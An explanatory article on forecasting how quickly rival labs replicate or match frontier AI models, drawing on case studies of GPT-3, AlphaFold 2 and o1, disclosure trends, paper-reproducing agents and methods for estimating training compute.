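# Forecasting how long a rival lab needs to replicate a frontier AI model from published results

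## What a replication forecast has to predict

When an AI company releases a model that outperforms all others, its rivals start building one as good. Governments and companies now try to forecast how long this will take. Suppose a lab publishes a paper on a new model that took 100 days to train, and a rival has a tenth as many chips of the same kind. The forecast has to predict when the rival will have an equally good model of its own.

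Plain division gives 1,000 days. That would be right if the rival had to repeat the same run, at the same efficiency, starting on the day the paper came out. In practice, gaps in computing power of that size go together with much shorter delays. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, yet the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Individual sites differ just as widely. A report by Ben Cottier, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, puts the computing capacity of Huawei's data center in Horinger at 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. The six-and-a-half-month lag is between countries rather than labs, and it measures test scores rather than the time needed to replicate a model. Still, the large difference between that lag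 and 1,000 days suggests that division leaves out most of what determines the delay.

### How a large model comes about

A large language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple, connected computing units. The strengths of the connections are called weights. The network's design is called its architecture, and most leading models use some form of the transformer, an architecture whose "attention" mechanism helps the network pick out the relevant parts of a text. The architecture determines which units are connected, and training adjusts the weights from random starting values.

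The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of building a model. Developers first collect and clean a very large amount of text and other data. In pre-training, they run this data through the network, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers make the resulting base model useful by training it further on chosen examples, rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. They alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification.

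The final training run is the single large run that produces the model, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into a model. Much of the work comes before the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of training the models they released, including post-training. Training those models accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to things like experiments at various scales, synthetic training data and models that were never released.

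A paper that discloses a model's architecture gives a rival only part of what it needs, and often a part it already had. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined the 48 language-model architectures added in 2025 to Hugging Face transformers, a widely used software library. In the library's code, 39 of them take at least two of their three core blocks from another model. For example, the attention code of Alibaba's Qwen3 differs from that of Meta's Llama by two added lines, two changed lines and a switch that is off by default. The released models also differ in data, training and scale. Part of this overlap in code reflects how the library's maintainers write it, and a small change can matter a great deal in training.

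Technical reports tend to omit those things. Of 40 reports on open-weight models (models whose trained weights the developer releases for download), 29 gave the amount of training text and 12 gave the compute. Only 2 described the mixture of data well enough for someone else to rebuild it. That last count is shaky, since language models coded the reports, no human has checked the coding, and the coders agreed poorly on this item. Developers of closed models can disclose even less. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the architecture, parameter count, hardware, training compute and construction of the dataset.

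### What counts as an equal

Replicating a model means training a new one from scratch with the same design and nearly the same performance. Matching a model means reaching its measured capability with any design. The replication lag is the time from a starting event to the rival's replication or match, and it has no definite value until the forecaster specifies both events.

Cottier's earlier *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), a set of case studies on models resembling OpenAI's GPT-3, sets a strict criterion for replication. A new model counts as a replication if its developers trained it from random initialization rather than from already trained weights, its architecture is identical to the original's, and its scores on the same benchmarks differ from the original's by no more than 2%. The training data need not be the same.

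Cottier calls the 2% threshold somewhat arbitrary. He chose it partly with Meta's copy of GPT-3 in mind, which scored about 2% worse on average over 14 benchmarks and so just passed. Such an average can hide large differences on individual benchmarks.

For frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest measured capability when released, the strict criterion is now of limited use. Outsiders cannot check for an identical architecture when the lab keeps it secret. A lab that publishes its architecture may well publish the weights too, and a rival who only wants the capability can then download them. The practical question is therefore usually when a rival will match the model's capability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this lag in days, from the date of an earlier frontier score to the date an open-weight model reached it. On December 3, 2026, he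 put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind. These figures depend on the choice of test but not on how the developers built the models. A model can match another on one benchmark and trail it on a second, so a forecast of matching has to name the test in advance.

### Four routes, and some more

Cottier distinguishes four routes by which a capability spreads from one developer to others:

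- Open publication, where the owner makes the model, code, dataset or idea publicly available or allows someone else to.
- Replication, in the strict sense above.
- Incremental research, where a team makes a relatively small change to an existing method and ends up with something comparable or better.
- Multiple discovery, where two teams arrive at the same idea or result independently.

The routes take very different amounts of time. Downloading published weights takes hours or days. Replication needs a full training run. Incremental research also needs a run, and time to find the improvement, although a good improvement can make the run cheaper. With multiple discovery, the publication plays no part, and the interval between the two models depends only on which lab started earlier or worked faster.

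Cottier left leaks and espionage out of scope because they did not seem to have been relevant up to then. A list drawn up today would need to add at least distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's report that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models for this purpose. Distillation requires an existing stronger model, so it cannot directly put a rival ahead of the leader, but it can help the rival catch up faster even when the stronger model's weights are secret.

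ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the cycling term "drafting" for everything a developer gains by following closely behind another. This includes distillation, efficiency gains that the leader has already proven, cheaper access to the same training environments and datasets, blog posts, gossip and theft. "Drafting" is a more useful term for forecasting than "distillation" because a rival who loses one of these channels may still have the others.

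### When the clock starts and stops

Take an invented example. A lab finishes training a model on January 1. It announces the model and opens it to customers on April 1, publishes a technical paper on June 1 and releases the weights on October 1. A rival, working independently of those weights, finishes training its match on February 1 of the following year and releases it on April 1. The lag could then be any of these:

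| Clock starts at | Until the rival's training ends | Until the rival's release |
|---|---|---|
| End of the lab's training | 13 months | 15 months |
| Announcement | 10 months | 12 months |
| Paper | 8 months | 10 months |
| Release of weights | 4 months | 6 months |

The two developers are the same in every row, but the longest figure is almost four times the shortest. Pairs of like events give similar figures, 13 months from training to training and 12 from release to release. Mixed pairs differ more because they add or subtract the time a developer held back a finished model, which can be very long. DeepMind's Gopher, the first model to beat GPT-3, existed seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but DeepMind didn't publish its own paper until a year later. DeepMind therefore took either seven or nineteen months to catch up, depending on whether the count ends at the model or the paper.

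The right pair of starting and ending events depends on the decision. For a government worried about what a foreign lab can do in private, a trained but unreleased model already counts as a replication, while a company worried about losing customers can wait for the release. The choice of starting event changes the measured lag, but the events also differ in how much they help rivals. Rivals learn from an announcement that something is possible, and they may learn from a paper how to do it. Once the weights are released, they have little need to build the model themselves. If the product came out two months before the paper, a lag counted from the paper doesn't account for anything the rival learned by using the product in those months.

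A forecast also has to allow for the possibility that the rival never replicates the model. A rival can run out of money, lose interest or move on to a better design, so averaging only the times of rivals that succeeded will give too short an estimate.

### From the paper to the rival's model

After the result is published, a rival has to go through seven stages: notice that the result matters, reconstruct the recipe, obtain chips, run experiments, carry out the final training run, post-train the model and release it.

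Cottier concluded that slowness at the noticing stage held back Google and DeepMind before GPT-3, when they already had the engineers, data and computing power. Noticing a headline model today probably takes only days, but noticing a method that few people have read about may still take months.

Reconstructing the recipe means working out whatever the paper omits, such as the data mixture or training settings, much of which takes experiments. A follower should in theory need fewer experiments than the leader did, because it can read published work, listen to rumors, and study the leader's model, or simply because it knows the goal is reachable and can stop trying other things. If so, the final run should take up a larger share of the follower's research computing. MiniMax's 22.6% fits that prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% does not. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on its video models. Without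 them, Denain and Wu estimate a lower bound of about 12%. The data cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, so it is plausible that followers need fewer experiments, but the saving has not been measured.

A lab's wait for chips can delay everything else. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying a Reuters account, reports that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) has delayed its releases because it lacks advanced chips. The US Department of Commerce had tightened its rules on how data centers rent computing capacity to Chinese customers.

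Distillation most obviously saves effort in post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from stronger ones. They still needed a base model to fine-tune, so this doesn't reduce the effort of pre-training.

The stages often overlap, so adding up their durations overestimates the total time. Suppose a rival needs one month to notice, two to reconstruct the recipe, three for experiments on the chips it has, five to obtain more chips, three for the final run, two for post-training and one for release. Done one after another, these stages take 17 months. But if the rival orders the chips when it starts reconstructing the recipe, they arrive five months later, just as the experiments end, and the total drops to 12 months. Faster delivery would then help only if the extra chips sped up the experiments,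 because the final run also has to wait for the recipe. If delivery took eight months instead of five, the total would rise to 15 months.

Some steps have to wait for others. The team can't start the final training run until its chips are in place and it has a recipe it trusts enough to use. The last round of post-training needs the finished base model, though the team can test its methods on an older one. A rival with little hardware also has to divide the same machines between its experiments and its final run.

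All of this assumes that the rival starts from nothing on the day the paper appears, which an established competitor rarely does. Suppose it began its own final training run a month earlier. If it needs two more months of training, two of post-training and one for release, its model comes out five months after the paper. An observer could conclude that the rival copied the result in five months, even though the paper may have contributed nothing. So a forecaster needs to know, or guess, which chips the rival had on the day of publication, which experiments it had done, and whether a run was under way. A newcomer with the same budget but none of these would have to go through every stage.

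### Who uses the answer

Politicians already cite the lag in policy arguments. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", which makes any slowdown look harmful. ChinaTalk uses similar numbers to argue nearly the reverse. It estimates that China is about 6–7 months behind, and would be 13–14 months behind if Chinese labs could not follow so closely. On that estimate, if American labs held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the American lead might hardly change. The argument depends on how much Chinese labs rely on released models to catch up, and a rival already partway through its own work would lose less.

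Developers face the question whenever they decide what to publish and when. Cottier estimates that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by nine, counting from when each could have been ready. He estimates that both did so partly to put off wide access to a powerful model. He thinks the delays slowed rivals significantly, but he did not estimate precisely by how much.

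## What a published result gives a rival

How much a delayed paper slows rivals depends on what they would have learned from it. At the least, they learn that the result is possible. A fuller paper also gives the architecture and the hyperparameters, settings that developers choose before training, such as how strongly each mistake changes the weights. Some developers also release their training code or dataset, and a few publish notes on what went wrong.

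For most of these items, Cottier estimated in his Rethink Priorities case studies how much time or compute each one saved the labs that followed GPT-3, or would have saved them if OpenAI had released it. Two of those labs were trying to replicate GPT-3. EleutherAI, a collective of mostly part-time volunteers, ended up with a smaller model, GPT-NeoX-20B, and Meta produced OPT-175B.

| What rivals get | Estimated saving | 90% interval |
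|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that a model like GPT-3 works | 6 months for DeepMind and Google | 1 to 18 months |
| All hyperparameters | 8% of the compute for a replication | 1% to 20% |
| Training code | 2 months for EleutherAI | 1 to 6 months |
| Training code | 2 weeks for Meta | 1 to 6 weeks |
| A large dataset and the code to prepare it | 4 weeks for EleutherAI | 1 to 10 weeks |

Cottier arrived at these figures by judgment, from project records and from conversations with people who had built such models.

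### What each item saves

Knowing that GPT-3 worked was valuable because in early 2020 few labs were sure that it would. One researcher told Cottier that several groups were already training larger models every few months, but many people did not yet see size as the main factor. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, thought GPT-3 had impressed researchers at the leading labs without surprising them. Cottier extrapolated the earlier growth in training compute and concluded that GPT-3 came about 11 months early. If OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling research behind it, he thinks another lab would have built a similar model in about six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. That puts a rough limit on what a lab can gain by hiding the existence of a result.

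Publishing a result does not guarantee that people notice it. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on May 28, 2020, without the blog post that usually accompanied its big results. Web searches for GPT-3 stayed low for about seven weeks, then rose sharply in mid-July, when early users of OpenAI's online service began posting examples of working software that the model had written.

Published hyperparameters save a rival compute. Labs usually find good values by training many small models and looking for a pattern that they can extend to the large one. Cottier estimates that this search takes about 16% of a project's compute. He halves that to estimate the saving from GPT-3's published values, because a rival without them could have started from the values for similar models. Such a search was impractical for EleutherAI's model with 20 billion parameters (weights), so EleutherAI based its settings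 on GPT-3's. Cottier says in one place that this saved two weeks and in another that it saved one month, which suggests that these estimates are rough.

Training code matters more to a small team than to a large one. EleutherAI's volunteers worked on theirs for over a year, whereas Meta had engineers who could write most of what they needed in weeks. Even complete code from OpenAI would have left both with work to do, because code for a large training run has to be adapted to the machines it runs on. EleutherAI also built its own dataset, the Pile, without outside funding and then published it. Meta used part of it for OPT-175B.

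Cottier has no estimate for published failures, but they could help a rival. Training at this scale sometimes becomes unstable, and the model's error suddenly jumps. The GPT-3 paper did not explain how OpenAI had dealt with this. Google later published a simple remedy with its PaLM model. It restarted training from about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. By then, Meta had already finished training OPT-175B, working out its own fixes during the run.

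Followers also learn from each other. In 2019 NVIDIA released Megatron-LM, a set of tools for training large models across many chips, and a 2021 paper extended it to thousands of chips. EleutherAI, Meta and the Israeli company AI21 Labs all built on it. Cottier calls this accumulation of tools, datasets and small models a "diffusion cascade" and ranks open-source tools as its most important part. A team that starts late can therefore use other followers' work as well as the original paper.

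The leading labs gain much less from late releases because they already have their own versions. Cottier was 90% confident that training code published a year or more after the model would speed up these labs' next releases by no more than a month. He also doubted that published weights were much help to anyone building a stronger model, though they helped people who wanted to adapt an existing one.

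### How much a delay buys

Cottier estimates publication delay by counting the months between the end of training and the paper, then subtracting three for evaluation and writing. His best guess is that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, seven months before its paper, which gives a delay of four months. Gopher's paper came a year after its training, which gives a delay of nine months. Gopher's training date comes from DeepMind's documentation. An OpenAI employee confirmed to the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had held the GPT-3 paper back, but the four-month figure depends on Cottier's guess about when training ended.

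A delay like this makes rivals look faster than they were. Counted from the end of GPT-3's training, DeepMind's seven months become about 14.

Delaying publication by a month may set a rival back by less than a month. DeepMind had started scaling up its language models soon after Geoffrey Irving joined from OpenAI in October 2019. Irving told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push", which suggests that an earlier paper would have brought Gopher forward, though probably by less than the full four months. A lab that had not thought of building such a model would have lost more time. Irving's move also shows that researchers can carry experience between labs before either lab publishes anything.

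The nine-month delay of the Gopher paper, by contrast, mainly kept rivals waiting for DeepMind's detailed account of training at that scale. By the time Gopher existed, everyone could read about GPT-3 and knew that larger models performed better. Going by the table, details like DeepMind's save a strong lab weeks.

### GPT-3: one paper, three followers

The GPT-3 paper gave the architecture and hyperparameters, but OpenAI did not release the training code, dataset or weights. Every rival lab had the same paper, so differences in how quickly they replicated the model must have come from something else.

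DeepMind trained Gopher in 920 hours during November and December 2020. Gopher has 280 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. DeepMind already had the chips, the engineers and a project under way. Cottier thinks DeepMind was unusually quick for such a large step and warns against generalising from this case. He estimates that Google's own researchers, who paid less attention to scaling, took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM.

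Meta published its replication 23 months after the original paper, but the project only began about 16 months after that paper. By Cottier's figures, Meta had a trained model 78 days after starting and took another four months to publish. Cottier names the cost of compute and the shortage of experienced people as the main reasons models like GPT-3 spread slowly. Both must have mattered less to Meta than to almost anyone else, so a late decision to try seems a more likely explanation for its delay. By waiting, Meta also got newer chips and better tools, and its final run cost roughly a seventh of what Cottier estimates OpenAI spent on its own.

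Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, took most of their model's design and hyperparameters from GPT-3, partly to reduce the risk of instability, but their training run was still interrupted many times. Over two months on 992 chips, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and, by their estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. The model's error also diverged several times, and the team responded by returning to an earlier point and lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). They also switched to a different training algorithm and then back. Meta published the team's logbook, so later teams could read about problems that earlier teams following GPT-3 had to discover for themselves.

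#### Did OPT-175B equal GPT-3?

Zhang and colleagues call OPT-175B "comparable" to GPT-3. They tested it on 16 standard language tasks and report that it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten and did worse on three. On the other three, both models gave erratic results. Their averages leave out two tasks, one that favoured GPT-3 and one that favoured OPT. The averages are close when the prompt contains no worked examples. When it does contain examples, they describe the models as similar in the text but write in the chart's caption that OPT lags behind.

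A blog post, *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* (2023), disputes the claim. It counts a replication as a failure if a model of similar or larger size doesn't match the results in the original GPT-3 paper, and it says both OPT-175B and BLOOM, another open model of about the same size, failed. It mainly argues that OPT may match GPT-3 on selected tasks but probably not on the much wider range that OpenAI tested. It also cites users' experience with OpenAI's newer models, which is weaker evidence because OpenAI had trained those models further.

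The post's explanations mostly concern things OpenAI had not published in detail. OpenAI filtered out low-quality text with a trained classifier, a step Meta skipped. Some of the Pile's many duplicates survived Meta's cleaning. Meta's dataset had about 180 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 500 billion for GPT-3. Both models were trained on 300 billion tokens, so OPT must have seen much of its text more than once. The post's other explanations are Meta's changes in the middle of the run and its use of a number format that handles very large values poorly. Any of these could be the cause, but nobody has trained a second OPT-175B with one of them corrected, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

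The length of the lag depends on whether OPT-175B counts as a replication of GPT-3. If it does, the first explicit replication took 23 months. If it doesn't, no public model had replicated GPT-3 when the post appeared in February 2023, more than 32 months after the paper. DeepMind and Google, however, had long had better models of their own by then.

Cottier considered data a minor obstacle because collecting it costs far less than compute or skilled staff. The blog post treats data and training strategy as the two main problems. Both views can be right, since a team can assemble enough text in a few weeks and still end up with a worse model because it doesn't know how the original developer chose and cleaned its data. A forecast that counts only the time spent collecting text would miss this loss of quality.

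#### Why did EleutherAI stop at 20 billion parameters?

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat group for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. In January 2021 the cloud company CoreWeave pledged free chips, and EleutherAI told its members that it had the resources to train a GPT-3. VentureBeat reported that the founders hoped to deliver a similar model as soon as August. EleutherAI finished training GPT-NeoX-20B on January 25, 2022, about 20 months after the GPT-3 paper. Black, Biderman and colleagues wrote in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) that it was, as far as they knew, the largest model of its kind with public weights. But it had about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters, used about 30% of the compute, and performed worse.

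The members attribute this to a shortage of chips. CoreWeave had a limited budget, and chips were scarce worldwide at the time. Sid Black, who did most of the work on the model, told Cottier there was a 40–50% chance that the team had the necessary skill and lacked only compute. Cottier thought this was overconfident, because a full-size run would have brought problems the team had never faced. He would say only that, with enough compute from the start, the team had a greater than 20% chance of succeeding by February 2022.

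The two views are hard to separate because the shortage of chips also limited what the team could learn. Stella Biderman, another leading contributor, told Cottier that they did less testing than they should have because they couldn't use as much compute for it as for training, and that they "probably got a bit lucky". With more chips, they would have had more practice as well as a bigger model. EleutherAI never had enough chips to attempt a model of GPT-3's size, so it never tested whether it had the skill to train one.

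Cottier's estimates suggest that EleutherAI would have saved only about three months out of 20 if OpenAI had published both its code and its data. EleutherAI would still have lacked the chips to train a full-size model.

### AlphaFold 2: close in seven months, from an outline

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind presented it at the end of 2020 at CASP14, a contest for such programs, but didn't publish the full method until July 15, 2021. A small academic team published a rival program, RoseTTAFold, the same day.

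According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the academics knew that AlphaFold 2 used attention to go directly from a set of related protein sequences to a finished structure. They also knew that one part of it was "equivariant", meaning that rotating the input rotates the output in the same way. They did not know the specific architecture, the measure of error DeepMind trained it to reduce, or DeepMind's training techniques.

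RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2 on the CASP14 proteins, scoring about 80% against about 90% on a measure of how well the predicted shape fits the real one. Epoch AI read these values off a chart, so they are approximate, but a ten-point gap is far too large for a strict replication. The academic team behind RoseTTAFold needed 64 chips for four weeks.

Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2, which would mean that its developers got most of the result with less compute. That estimate is fragile because it implies a peak speed of about 30 trillion operations per second for each chip, and the same chips can do about four times as many in a mode designed for neural networks. If the team used that mode with the same efficiency, RoseTTAFold took about twice as much compute as AlphaFold 2.

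DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's trained weights and the code for running it, but not the code for training it. A group led by biologists at Columbia and Harvard, with engineers from EleutherAI, Stability AI and NVIDIA, wrote the missing training code and trained its own version, OpenFold, in 2022. The group could follow DeepMind's detailed published description, whereas the RoseTTAFold team had started before publication and had to invent much of its own method. The OpenFold group was also in less of a hurry, because anyone who wanted to predict protein structures could already download AlphaFold 2. So OpenFold does not show how quickly a rival can copy a fully described system when it badly needs one.

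### o1: four months, from a hint

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the reasoning models, in September 2024. These models work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. OpenAI said that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, and that the model improved when it had more time to think. OpenAI did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released DeepSeek-R1 about four months later, in January 2025. R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks, and DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on how it had trained the model.

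The lag was only about six weeks if counted from the full version of o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. But OpenAI had probably finished the model some time before announcing it, so the time from one trained model to the next could be much longer than four months.

DeepSeek could move fast partly because it had already trained a strong base model, DeepSeek-V3, and only had to add reasoning in post-training to produce R1. A rival that had to build the base model first would have taken longer, however much OpenAI disclosed. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's total training compute, though it calls its figure for o1 speculative.

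Other labs also followed within months. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. If the rumour is true, Anthropic spent about two weeks working out the idea and most of the remaining five months turning it into a product.

Epoch AI compares this pattern to the four-minute mile. Once one lab has shown that something can be done, others put serious effort into doing it too. OpenAI could keep its method secret, but selling a reasoning model necessarily revealed that such models work.

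### Does fuller disclosure mean a shorter lag?

The idea seems almost obvious, but the three cases don't fit it.

| Original | What followers could learn at first | Follower | Time from announcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Architecture and hyperparameters | Gopher | 7 months to trained model | Better |
| GPT-3 | The same | GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 months to trained model | Clearly worse |
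| GPT-3 | The same, plus newer tools | OPT-175B | 23 months to release | Disputed |
| AlphaFold 2 | Outline of the design | RoseTTAFold | 7 months to paper | Close |
| o1 | General idea of the method | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months to release | Close on some benchmarks |

GPT-3's explicit replication took the longest, although OpenAI disclosed the most about that model. A rival caught up with o1, the model OpenAI disclosed the least about, in four months. Taken alone, these cases would suggest that secrecy speeds rivals up.

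That conclusion would be wrong, because too many other things changed between the cases. In 2020 most labs weren't trying to build anything like GPT-3, but by late 2024 several well-funded companies were competing directly with OpenAI and following its releases closely. GPT-3's followers also had to train an enormous model from scratch, while DeepSeek added a training stage to a model it already had. The followers had different goals, too. Meta wanted to copy GPT-3 closely, while the RoseTTAFold team could publish a useful model that scored ten points below AlphaFold 2.

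GPT-3 gives a cleaner comparison because every rival had the same paper. Their lags still ranged from 7 to 23 months, a spread much larger than the time Cottier thinks further disclosure would have saved. DeepMind already had a project, Meta started late, and EleutherAI ran short of chips.

The cases are good evidence that a capable rival can come close to a new result in well under a year from little more than an outline, so a lab that keeps its method secret can't count on a long lead. They are also good evidence that a detailed paper doesn't lead to quick replication unless someone with the necessary chips decides to attempt it.

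Examples like AlphaFold 2 and o1 can't show how many months a particular disclosure saves. Measuring that would require comparing two similar rivals, one with the information and one without. The sample is also biased, since these two are well known as examples because someone followed quickly. Cases where rivals tried for years and failed for lack of one unpublished detail would be harder to find, because companies seldom announce such failures.

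Cottier's item-by-item estimates are rough, but they are more useful for forecasting than a rule based on these three lags. They suggest adding weeks for a strong lab, and a few months for a small team, when the developer withholds its code. Epoch AI points out that even a rival that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release might need about three months for a new training run, during which the leader would move further ahead.

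### What developers disclose now

Labs used to publish a good deal about their models. In all nine cases in the Rethink Priorities study, including GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM, the developers disclosed the architecture and hyperparameters, but five withheld their training code and only EleutherAI released its whole dataset. Cottier suggests that labs published so many details because doing so made their results more credible and helped them recruit researchers, who like to have their work recognised. He expected the leading labs to become more secretive as models grew more valuable and more open to misuse.

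In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld even the model's architecture. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere scored AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before, though part of the drop may come from changes to the questions and the list of companies. The researchers found companies especially secretive about training data and compute, two of the things a rival most wants to know.

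The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. That is about as long as the lag between the best American and Chinese models. By the time such a paper appears, a close rival may have found its own solution, but a newcomer could still learn a lot from it.

Some of the most useful disclosures now come from followers. DeepSeek explained how to train a reasoning model when OpenAI would not, and Epoch AI reports that several Chinese companies released open-weight models after DeepSeek's R1. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek as a reason for opening its ERNIE 4.5. After GPT-3, EleutherAI, Meta and the group behind BLOOM also published their models in reaction to OpenAI's secrecy. A third lab may therefore learn more from the second lab than from the leader, so the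 date of the second lab's publication can matter more than the date of the leader's announcement when forecasting how long the third lab will need.

Rivals can't count on labs continuing to release open weights. According to Epoch AI, Alibaba was still releasing most of its models openly in April 2026 but keeping its best ones closed. Meta, which had argued publicly for open models in 2024, was now preparing a closed one, with open versions to follow "eventually". Open weights also don't fully show how a model was made. As Türkoğlu's count suggested, the reports released with them rarely explain the data mixture fully, and critics of OPT-175B thought the data was one of the things Meta had got wrong.

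### Agents that reproduce papers

AI agents, which can write and run code with little supervision, could make a paper more useful to its readers. If an agent can turn a description of a method into working software, it matters less whether the original developers release their code.

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace et al., 2025) tested whether AI agents could replicate 20 recent machine-learning papers by writing all the code from scratch and rerunning the experiments, without seeing the original code. The researchers split each replication into small steps and had a language model grade the results. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned about 21% of the available credit. On a subset of three papers, people with or studying for doctorates in machine learning reached about 41% after 48 hours, compared with about 27% for OpenAI's o1.

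Agents have become much better at long programming tasks since those models came out, so the scores are best read as a starting point from early 2025. The test also leaves out much of what makes a frontier model hard to replicate. Its papers were written to explain the method, and they describe experiments that fit on modest hardware. A rival lab has to work from a report that omits important parts, and then get the software to run on thousands of chips that sometimes fail.

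Cottier's estimates suggest roughly how much time a perfect agent of this kind would have saved in 2020. Turning the GPT-3 paper into good training code would have had about the same effect as OpenAI publishing its own code. It would have saved EleutherAI around two months and Meta around two weeks. Weaker teams would have gained the most, while DeepMind would have gained very little because it had its own software.

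An agent might save a rival more time by filling in what the paper omits. It could propose hundreds of data mixtures or training settings, write the experiments and analyse the results, all of which researchers now do. But each experiment has to run on the rival's chips, so a lab short of compute could try only a few of the proposals.

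## From a compute budget to a training time

The length of a rival's final training run depends on how many operations the model needs and how fast the rival's chips can do them. A forecaster can often estimate both from a technical report with simple arithmetic. Estimating training time from a sum of money takes more guesswork, because chip prices vary widely and most of the money is spent on work other than the final run.

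### Counting the operations

For an ordinary transformer, the usual estimate of training compute is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. To process one token, the network multiplies by each parameter once and adds up the results, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For GPT-3 and OPT-175B, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens each, C is about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

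Parameter count alone can be a misleading guide to training compute. The Chinese model PanGu-alpha has 207 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, but its training compute was about a sixth of GPT-3's because its developers trained it on only about 40 billion tokens. D has to be the number of tokens processed, which can differ from the size of the dataset. For OPT-175B, using the 180 billion tokens in Meta's dataset would give an estimate 40% too low.

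Some leading models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. For these models, N has to be the number of active parameters, those used to process a given token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count would make the estimate 18 times too high. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which includes V3's training, is similar at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

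The formula omits the work of comparing tokens with each other, which is minor for short texts and grows with their length. It also covers only pre-training. For a model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, a forecaster must add that compute separately, but developers seldom disclose it. Lennart Heim, a specialist in AI computing, told Cottier that even for well-documented models, the estimates in Epoch AI's database were generally right to within a factor of two.

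### When the developer discloses neither number

If the developer names the chips and the length of the run, a forecaster can estimate the training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and a guess at utilisation, the share of peak speed that the run achieved. OPT-175B can be used to test this method because its true training compute is known. Meta used 992 of Nvidia's A100 chips, each with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, for about two months. A typical guess of 40% for utilisation gives an estimate of 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP, twice the true figure. That guess is reasonable for the hours when the chips were training, but they weren't training for much of the two months.

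Assuming the wrong number format can add a second error. A chip works roughly twice as fast when it uses numbers half as precise, so the forecast will be off by a factor of two or more. Epoch AI's estimate for RoseTTAFold, for example, changes about fourfold depending on which chip mode is assumed.

Speed and price give only an indirect clue to a model's size. To produce each token, a chip has to read the active parameters from memory, so a fast model probably has few of them. Suppose a machine can read 10 trillion bytes per second and produces 100 tokens per second for a single user. The model can then have at most 100 billion active parameters if each is stored in one byte, or 200 billion if each is stored in half a byte. Providers also use tricks to speed up their models, and the price includes a profit margin that outsiders don't know. Epoch AI uses speed only to suggest that OpenAI's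 "mini" models have several times fewer parameters than the full ones. Speed and price also give no information about D, so an estimate of training compute that relies on them could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

Benchmark scores are another substitute. A forecaster can measure how scores rise with compute across models whose compute is known, then use that trend to estimate the new model's compute from its score. This assumes that all labs use compute about equally well, which they don't. DeepSeek-R1, for example, seems to have needed far less compute than o1 for similar scores on some benchmarks. The estimate is therefore a better guide to what a typical lab would need to reach that score than to what this particular lab used. The typical lab's requirement may be more useful for predicting a rival's progress.

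Estimates of training compute by different methods can differ widely. Naver, a South Korean internet company, announced a version of its HyperClova model with 204 billion parameters in May 2021. An online database gave its training compute as 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, without a source. Cottier's calculation from the parameters and the 560 billion tokens in Naver's press release came to 6.85 × 10²³. He also had an estimate of about 6 × 10²³, extrapolated from the hardware and training time of a smaller HyperClova model. The database figure would be right if Naver had trained the model on only about 44 billion tokens. Cottier settled on 5 × 10²³ but was only 50% confident that HyperClova was at least as powerful as GPT-3.

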